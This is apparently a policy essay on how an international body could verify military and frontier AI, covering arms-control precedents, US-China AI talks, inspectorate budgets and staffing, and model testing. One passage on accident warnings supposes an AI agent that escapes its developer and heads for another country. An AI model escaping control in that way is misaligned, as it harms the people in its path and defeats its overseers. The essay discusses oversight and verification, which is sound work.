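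Still, new treaties have become less common. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a loss of mutual trust, which they think rivals need to accept verification. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that good monitoring can replace trust, as long as it does not expose too much. History gives the model some support. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book, argues that domestic political upheaval can make an agreement more likely.

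CNAS finds that the most important factor in whether limits on a weapon work is how useful the weapon is. States lost little by giving up lasers designed to blind people permanently, because they kept lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Simple bans have usually lasted longer than rules about how to use a weapon. Attempts to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities collapsed during the world wars. Complicated rules have worked mainly between two parties in peacetime, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties.

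Inspectors were often unnecessary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships without providing for verification, but navies could watch each other's shipyards. According to CNAS, arms control depended on each state having some way to see whether its rivals were complying, and on its fear that they would retaliate if it cheated.

Most of these factors count against an agreement on military AI. Armies expect it to be very useful, many countries have it, and "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas". This history can help predict which proposals will meet resistance, but it cannot prove that a particular AI agreement is impossible. The database contains the agreements that governments signed, so it cannot show why others never came about. The cases are few, many involve the same two superpowers, and nearly all concern physical weapons. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied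 account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries, but the secrecy trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that share.

### Where governments stand

The United States has made the firmest public objection. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September 2026 that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Washington objects partly because it believes it is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country in the lead also has more secrets to lose. The objection is hard to reconcile with Trump's offer to lead an AI verification system for biological weapons,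 unless that system would mainly inspect other countries.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Secrecy also protects a small arsenal more than a large one, since an enemy that knew where every weapon was might hope to destroy them all. The same reasoning could apply to a country that thinks it is behind in AI. Xi Jinping often says that AI must stay under human control, but in his reported remarks at the autumn summits he proposed no way to verify that it does.

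Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 is a clear example of the trade-off. Ukrainian drones had recently struck Russian bomber bases, and Putin claimed that NATO specialists had helped. He dismissed the idea of letting Americans inspect such bases in those circumstances. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Russia also wants each state to define human control for itself.

The European Union's record on inspection is mixed. It supported inspections for biological weapons in 2001 and now requires technology companies to accept outside scrutiny, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its members mostly run their own defence policies, which differ. But they have experience of inspectors who answer to no single government, because Euratom, the European nuclear agency, has checked civil nuclear material in its member states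 since around 1960.

Many governments in the global South want binding rules because they expect to buy AI-enabled weapons, or to be attacked with them, more than to build them. In 2025, 49 African states backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026). But governments that support rules may still be wary of inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers can largely decline, and a new inspectorate might repeat that arrangement. Governments in the global South also disagree with one another. India, which has a large arms industry, voted against the first such UN resolution in 2023.

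The three big military powers already admit international inspectors to declared chemical sites, so their objections to inspection depend on what an inspector would see. They might be more willing to admit a body that asked to see less.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (SCMP, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, both governments afterwards published short texts announcing the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the Americans write "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promise the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese write "AI" and "in" November. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave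 the technology "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in November he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not give either country access to the other's models.

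The White House text does not define an incident, and specialists disagree about what should count as one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their companies report incidents, and would need technical staff to handle the messages.

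A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but the quote, as carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

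Bessent's own account is also imprecise. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should start without a human being involved. The last version would allow the autonomous weapons that campaigners want to ban, because a general who orders a thousand drones to search a city and attack any soldiers they find is involved in starting the operation.

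On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear war and other subjects. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but a Greek translation of the declaration contains no such pledge. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

| Arrangement | What the parties promised | What an outsider could check |
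|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether the meetings take place |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | To set up a channel, with no published duty to report anything in particular | Whether it exists; a missing warning shows only if the incident comes to light another way |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account; nothing in writing | Nothing |
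| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | A dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date; nothing on AI | Whether the talks take place |

Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees some value in the talks, because they may help each government understand the risks.

### Would rivals warn each other?

Daley examines a more ambitious bargain, in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint office monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training. Each would give up some secrecy in return for not being surprised by the other. Such surprises are dangerous because a government that suddenly discovers a rival's breakthrough may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

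Whether both countries will agree to warn each other of breakthroughs depends on what share of them each expects to make. Suppose that hiding a breakthrough gains 6 points for the country that makes it and loses 10 for the other. If each expects to make five breakthroughs, secrecy leaves each with 5 × 6 − 5 × 10, a loss of 20 points, so both would prefer to exchange warnings. If one expects to make eight of the ten, secrecy gains it 8 × 6 − 2 × 10, or 28 points, and it will refuse. With these invented numbers, a country prefers secrecy once it expects to make more than five-eighths of the breakthroughs.

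Daley argues that if being first by a few months could bring lasting dominance, only the country behind would welcome warnings. American officials talk as though their country is well ahead. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips, and his government tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Believing that it is well ahead or that it can catch up doesn't make a country keen to share its plans.

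Even two willing states would need checks, because each does best by receiving warnings and sending none. The checks must also work fast. If inspectors discover an undeclared training run after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Declarations of training runs would also miss some new abilities, because a model can gain them without another large run, for example by spending more computing time on each answer.

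Warnings about accidents are an easier place to start. A government whose AI agent has escaped gives up little by warning the country the agent is about to hit, and the warning may keep the accident from being mistaken for an attack. The government does have to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal what its model can do. A government that attacked on purpose could also send a warning and call the attack an accident, so the country receiving the warning would want to see logs before believing it.

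### Agreements that do not need everyone

Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states write their own treaty on autonomous weapons, as an earlier group did for cluster munitions. That group agreed on its goal before starting in 2007, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. By their count, 111 states have joined the resulting ban. The United States, Russia and China have not, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania left the ban in March 2025 because it feared Russia, which suggests that such a treaty is weakest among members that feel most threatened.

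The cluster munitions treaty also has no inspectors, though its members must report on destroying their stocks. An AI pact among allies could go further, because they have less to fear from each other's inspectors. Members could test sealed attack records on their own drones and publish how often the records failed. These tests would produce error rates that no current proposal can offer, but they wouldn't show what non-members were doing.

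Arms buyers can require checks on weapons without a treaty. A policy brief by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah, summarised by The Future Society, covers AI-enabled weapons in Africa, where buyers often cannot test sellers' claims about a weapon's software. One study found that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024. Gor and Yeboah want contracts to require sellers to declare autonomous functions and targeting limits, share test evidence, and report incidents and important changes. Independent assessors would check the weapon on delivery and after every update, and the buyer could suspend or cancel the contract if the seller's claims proved false. Countries could save money by sharing regional assessors, as they already pool some nuclear expertise through the African Commission on Nuclear Energy.

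This idea avoids much of the secrecy problem, because the seller wants to please the buyer, who will own the weapon anyway. Checking after each update also addresses the problem of armies changing their software once inspectors have left, at least when the update comes from the seller. But a small buyer with few suppliers has little power to insist, which is why the brief proposes that African states set common conditions. Sellers may also fear that assessors will leak their software to competitors. The conditions cover what a weapon can do when it arrives, but the buyer's army decides how to use it. They would not apply to weapons that the United States, China and Russia build for themselves.

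Confidence-building measures are even less demanding. They are voluntary steps, such as notifications and visits, that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships should behave near each other. CNAS suggests similar rules for uncrewed ships. Other navies could check compliance by watching the ships, without seeing the software. This kind of checking would not work for AI in nuclear command, because there is nothing to watch.

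Governments could also test verification equipment together before they agree on what to verify. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent about twenty years doing this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing for AI, starting if necessary with separate national or unofficial exercises. Engineers would measure what each device detects and what sensitive information it reveals.

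## The staff, powers and money the body would need

Governments can test verification equipment without a treaty, but somebody has to employ the engineers, keep the results and decide what to do when a device raises an alarm. The UN set up several AI institutions in 2025 and 2026, and none of them can do that work yet.

### What the UN already has

In August 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members summarise existing research in one report a year and may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue lasts up to two days. Both are limited to non-military AI, so the panel could not assess an autonomous weapon even from published papers. Neither has its own budget. The Secretary-General must support them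 "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, neither is a regulator.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that governments need evidence to make good AI policy but may miss the chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. Inspectors face the same problem. An inspectorate could collect some of that evidence earlier, which the panel can't do because it has to work from existing research.

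UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers the military side. In June 2026 it opened a centre on AI, peace and security, which does research, brings governments and companies together, and produces guidance and training, according to UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026). Its director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all given it money, Boston 25 News reported. These rivals probably agreed to pay because the centre does not inspect them. In October the centre added a forum that will write voluntary guidelines for companies and a lexicon of terms such as "autonomy", according to WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026). The lexicon could be useful to inspectors, since governments still disagree about what human control means.

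The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants governments to finish the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But he leaves office at the end of December, and in his reported remarks he did not say who would oversee the models or what they could demand. The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, according to *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

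None of these institutions may enter a building, demand a document or examine a model without the owner's consent.

### What working inspectorates have

The body would resemble an existing inspectorate much more than a scientific panel. The figures below are approximate, and those for the AI institutes date from 2024 and 2025.

| Organisation | Yearly budget | Staff | Strongest power | Main limit |
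|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, nuclear inspections only | €150 million | Around 300 inspectors, plus analysts and technicians | Routine inspections, and wider access at 24 hours' notice in most states | States can still keep inspectors out |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | €80 million | 500 | Challenge inspections anywhere | No state has ever requested one |
| Test-ban treaty organisation | $130 million | 300 | A worldwide network of sensors | No inspections until the treaty takes effect |
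| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | Tests of advanced models, some before release | Companies must agree |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Far fewer | The same | Companies must agree |

The IAEA does a lot of work for about the price of two F-35 fighter jets. In 2025 its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

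The IAEA's biggest problems are legal and political, so more inspectors would not solve them. Some states with little or no nuclear material signed an early version of a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the agency's inspection rights. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about those states. In Iran the agency has inspection rights but cannot use them. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, a Turkish report, quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying in September 2026 that he had been forced to withdraw his inspectors. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June, they had verified nothing in Iran for more than six months.

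Late payments are another problem. The United States and China together provide 45% of the agency's budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to a commentary republished in nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Grossi warned in June that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. If the new body depended on the same two governments for nearly half its income, either could weaken it by paying late, even while accepting its inspections.

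The OPCW has the strongest powers on paper. Its executive council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But no state has asked for one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Governments seem to worry that they would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The power may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure that.

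OPCW members have made more use of the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. They created it in 2018 by 82 votes to 24, over Russia's objections. Under the consensus rule that governs talks on biological and autonomous weapons, Russia could have blocked it. By early 2024 the team had blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in three towns and Islamic State for an attack in a fourth. But it was slow, and its report on the 2018 attack in Douma came out nearly five years later.

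The test-ban organisation has no right to inspect anything yet, because the 1996 treaty cannot take effect until several more states, including the United States and China, ratify it. But its sensors already operate, and it sends their data to all its members, who draw their own conclusions. The body could also begin by collecting and sharing evidence before it had the right to inspect sites.

The British and American AI institutes have the most relevant skills, as the British test of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network showed. But each answers to a single government, so China would probably not accept a finding from either.

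### What inspectors learned in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let weapons inspectors go wherever they wanted. Governments lent the first inspectorate, UNSCOM, most of its staff, and reports that American intelligence had used it for eavesdropping did it lasting damage. In 1999 the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil sales. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, took tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that information flow only from them to UNMOVIC.

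UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, while an American army was gathering nearby, and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. Blix later said his teams had visited a few dozen sites suggested by intelligence agencies, found something at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles either.

The body should use intelligence to decide where to look, have its own inspectors check it, and give no information back to whoever supplied it. In Iraq, most of the tips were wrong, and inspectors found this out only because they could go and look. They had that access because of a Security Council order and a threat of invasion. Nobody could put similar pressure on the United States, China or Russia, so the body would often be unable to check tips about them.

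### What each job would require

| Function | Skills | Data access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and registries | Auditors, customs specialists, database engineers | Chip sales, drone registers, laboratory declarations | A duty on states to declare and to answer questions |
| Satellite and open-source analysis | Image analysts, linguists, trade specialists | Commercial images, company and customs records | None for public sources; agreements with states for customs records |
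| Weapons forensics | Electronics, software and explosives engineers | Wreckage, sealed attack records, reference copies of parts | Access to attack sites, and the right to remove wreckage and open records |
| Model testing | AI engineers, biologists, cybersecurity specialists | The model, with and without its safeguards, and the developer's own test results | A duty on developers to provide access |
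| Data-centre inspection | Chip, power and network engineers | Inventories, power readings, job records | Entry, and the right to install sealed equipment |
| Biological analysis | Microbiologists, geneticists, doctors | Samples, medical records, DNA orders | Entry, and the right to take samples and send them abroad |
| Campaign monitoring | Data scientists, linguists, people who know local politics | Platforms' account records, AI companies' customer records, payments | A duty on companies to preserve and disclose records; court orders for payments |
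| Secure evidence handling | Cryptographers, archivists, lawyers | Everything above, in separate compartments | Protection of the archive from searches, and secrecy rules that bind staff |

An international organisation can rarely compel a company directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring each member to pass laws that make its companies declare their chemicals and admit inspectors. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, because private companies hold most of the records the body would want. Even then, a government breaking the agreement could protect a company helping it do so.

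Some of these jobs are cheap to start. The body could buy the kind of satellite images the IAEA uses on the open market. It would not need its own biology laboratory, because it could do as the OPCW does and send each sample to at least two outside laboratories whose accuracy it has tested. This costs less than running a large laboratory and makes the result harder to dismiss as one country's work.

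Weapons forensics is harder to outsource because military drones vary so much. Investigators would need a collection of common drones, parts and software to compare with wreckage. They could buy many of these or borrow captured ones from armies, but no army would lend its own newest drone.

The body would need travelling teams to respond to incidents. After a cyberattack, the victim has to copy and seal its logs before routine deletion destroys them, and many victims could not do this alone. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures reported by Mediafax. Without outside help, the body's evidence and findings would come mostly from rich countries.

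Model testing has a similar gap. allAfrica reports that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that blocks a question about pathogens in English might miss the same question in one of those languages. An international staff could test for such failures better than either of the national institutes.

### How many inspectors?

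The earlier false-alarm example had 10,000 sites, ten of them in violation, and a screening method that raised about 109 alarms. If the method raises that many each year, and each alarm needs a ten-day visit from six inspectors, the visits take 109 × 6 × 10 = 6,540 person-days a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the body needs about 65 inspectors.

The number depends mostly on how often the screening flags an innocent site. The table keeps everything else the same, including the nine violators that the screening catches.

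| Innocent sites wrongly flagged | Alarms a year | Person-days | Inspectors at 100 field days each | Inspectors at 50 field days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,140 | 11 | 23 |
| 1% | 109 | 6,540 | 65 | 131 |
| 5% | 509 | 30,540 | 305 | 611 |
| 10% | 1,008 | 60,480 | 605 | 1,210 |

Fifty days a year per inspector is probably more realistic. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or a little under 50 days for each of around 300 inspectors. They spend the rest of the year preparing, writing reports and training.

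A desk review before each visit would save a lot of travel. If two analysts spent five days on every alarm, 109 alarms would take 1,090 person-days, or about five full-time analysts. If they cleared half of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, the remaining 59 alarms would need about 35 inspectors instead of 65. In practice the analysts would also clear a few real violators by mistake, so the body should check their work by inspecting a random sample of the sites they had cleared.

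Specialisation pushes the number back up, because an expert on drone software cannot take samples in a biology laboratory. If the body divided 65 inspectors equally among five specialisms, each would have 13 people, enough for two teams of six. A third suspicious laboratory in the same ten days would have to wait, and its staff could remove the evidence within hours.

The body might cost €150 million to €200 million a year, not much more than the IAEA spends on nuclear inspections. Those inspections cost about €11,000 for each day an inspector spends in the field, including laboratories, cameras and office staff. At that rate, 6,540 days would cost about €70 million a year. A model-testing department the size of the British institute would add about €75 million, and campaign monitoring would make up the rest. This estimate leaves out the computers needed to run the largest models and the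 secure buildings to keep them in, so the real figure could be much higher.

Access is the bigger problem. Most of these 109 visits would be short-notice inspections of undeclared places, which the OPCW has had the right to make for 29 years but has never made.

### Hiring people who could work for an AI company

A senior UN specialist earns very roughly $150,000 a year, usually free of income tax. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The body could not match those salaries, but most of the jobs in the table above do not need people who can build a frontier model. Power engineers, auditors, image analysts and microbiologists are easier to find. The shortage would be worst in testing models and checking data-centre records, where a good engineer on the other side could fool a mediocre inspector.

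Many experts want to take part. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on the UN panel, according to the United Nations. But panel members can keep their jobs, as co-chair Yoshua Bengio has at the Université de Montréal, whereas an inspector who also worked for an AI company would have a conflict of interest. The body could offer two- or three-year posts to researchers on leave from universities, alongside a small permanent staff. These researchers would bring recent knowledge, which matters in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Some would hope to work for a company they had just inspected, so they would need to wait a year or two before taking a job there.

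The panel's membership rules are a good model for the body's recruitment. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The limit on employers could matter as much to the body as the limit on nationality, because a few companies have trained a large share of the specialists.

### Depending on the companies

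Companies have become keener on outside testing. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would place independent evaluators inside leading AI companies, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar schemes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless other measures back them up. A paper she co-wrote also warns of capture, in which evaluators come to serve those they check.

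The risk of capture seems greater for AI than for nuclear inspection. The IAEA can weigh a can of plutonium on its own scales, but this body would need the company's model, probably the company's computers, and engineers who know how both work. It could reduce the risk by choosing its own tests, paying its own testers, and publishing the name of any company that refused access. A levy on large data centres would make the body less dependent on governments that pay late, but the money should pass through national treasuries so that no company could threaten to withhold it.

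Governments that buy AI could also use their purchasing power to make companies accept inspection as a condition of sale. At Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. allAfrica reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every buyer to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency. Barbados is too small to get such terms alone, but a group of countries that included the European Union might succeed. This would work for commercial models, but not for models that a state trains for its own army.

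### Keeping the evidence secret

The body's archive of sealed attack records, chip inventories and unreleased test results would be a target for major intelligence agencies. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their hire car contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. At the time the OPCW was studying the Douma attack and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England.

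The body would protect information best by holding as little of it as possible. It could keep hashes of records and leave the records with their owners. It should not store the weights of advanced models, because a thief who copied them could run the models without safeguards. Its staff would test each model at the developer's site or on an isolated computer that both sides had examined. This would give the developer more chances to interfere, for example by supplying a weaker version of the model. Testers would therefore need to compare the supplied model's hash and some of its answers with those of the version on sale.

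Staff can also leak internal documents. In 2019, leaked documents showed that an OPCW engineer had questioned his colleagues' account of how gas cylinders had reached two buildings in Douma, and Russia used them to attack the OPCW's whole report. An inspectorate that publishes its staff's disagreements along with its conclusions loses some authority at first, but later leaks do it less harm.

### One agency or several

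UNIDIR's director has said of AI governance in general that "the goal is not a single, unified framework", and he prefers better coordination among existing efforts. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, takes a similar view. Her *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) proposes linking the international network of government AI testing institutes with the UN panel, so that they agree on what to measure and how.

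A network would suit the way governments already work. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that UN work on AI developed in separate discussions on arms control, human rights and development. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and autonomous weapons each have their own treaty or talks, with their own members and lawyers. A new agency would have to take over some of that work or duplicate it. It would also be easier to disable than a network, since a budget crisis or a dispute with one powerful member could stop all its inspections.

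But AI doesn't fit these divisions well. The UN panel is not allowed to consider military AI, and the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* excludes civilian AI. If an army adapted a commercial model, the panel could discuss the model only before the army received it, and the military talks could cover it only afterwards. A single agency could follow the model throughout. It could also use the same expensive specialists for different work, with AI engineers testing models for biology one month and for cyberattacks the next.

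A reasonable compromise is a small central office that serves several specialised bodies. The office would run the secure archive, buy satellite images, employ the AI engineers and train inspectors. It would send biological findings to the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, and findings about other weapons to the parties to whatever treaty eventually covers them. The office would need its own right to examine both civilian and military uses of a model, or it would have the same gap in coverage as the specialised bodies.

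A separate body should handle disinformation. Weapons inspectors need access to a country and a workable relationship with its government for years. If their colleagues announced during an election campaign that the government was running fake accounts, it could refuse the inspectors visas. Disinformation findings are also needed sooner, because voters need them within days, while nuclear inspectors took eighteen years to get back to the Syrian site. And fewer governments would join a combined organisation than a weapons inspectorate alone, because governments that agree nobody should make a pandemic virus can still disagree about free speech.

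Separating the weapons and disinformation bodies has a drawback. The same group may use AI agents to break into a political party's computers and then to spread what they stole, so each body would hold only part of the evidence. The two could share technical facts, such as server addresses and hashes, without sharing staff, management or conclusions. The disinformation body would probably work best as a group of research institutes in many countries, under published rules, with no government on its board. It would have no power to demand data, but this would limit it less than it would limit weapons inspectors, because much of a disinformation campaign is public.

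### Who acts on a finding

Inspectors report their findings, and governments decide how to respond. According to Dünya, US energy secretary Chris Wright said in September 2026 that the IAEA's Board had taken the step needed to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China can veto any action the Council might take. If the Council also decided how to respond to the new body's findings, those findings would have little effect on the five permanent members or their friends.

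Treaty members can impose some penalties without outside approval. In April 2021, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, a mild punishment for using chemical weapons. Members of an AI agreement could go further by deciding in advance that a state that refused an inspection would lose access to something they control, such as advanced chips. Few companies make these chips, so the threat could be serious if all the countries where those companies operate joined. The United States would be the hardest to punish because much of the chip supply depends on it.

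Officials also tend to want attribution when they expect it to help them. At the same meeting in September, the head of Russia's state nuclear company complained that the IAEA only records attacks on the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and asked it to name those responsible. The agency has so far continued only to record them, which helps it keep working with both sides. The body would constantly face requests to name those responsible. Giving attribution to a separate team, as the OPCW did, would be safer because a government angry about an accusation would have less reason to expel routine inspectors.

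### What to build first

Governments could build much of this capacity without a treaty. They will have an early chance to add some of it in 2027, when the General Assembly can reconsider the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. It would make sense to start with the parts that need the least consent.

1. A small secretariat with a secure archive, agreed terms, contacts on duty day and night, and a list of experts whom it could call on. A few dozen people could run it on voluntary contributions.
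2. Analysts who use satellite images and public records. They should spend the first year or two on test cases with known answers and publish how often they were wrong. Since staffing depends so heavily on false alarms, nobody should decide how many inspectors to hire before seeing these results.
3. Shared model testing by the existing national institutes, with the same tests run in several countries. The UN also supports 27 AI training centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), and some of these could test models in local languages. This would give poorer countries a practical reason to join. Dwan recalls that some of them suspected earlier talk of AI safety of being a way to keep the technology from them.
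4. Investigators who go only where a government invites them, for example to the victim of a cyberattack or to a country where a foreign drone has crashed. They need the consent of the country that was attacked, but not of the suspected attacker.
5. Registers of chips and large data centres, followed by visits to check them. Allies could begin among themselves, but the visits would tell the world little until the United States and China took part.
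6. Short-notice inspections of undeclared sites. These need a treaty, national laws to back it up, and decisions by majority vote.

The treaty should also ensure that members use short-notice inspections, which have gone unused at the OPCW. Each member could have a small annual quota of inspections and be expected to use it on friends as well as rivals. If Canada inspected a Norwegian data centre every spring, a request to visit a Chinese or an American one would look less like an accusation.
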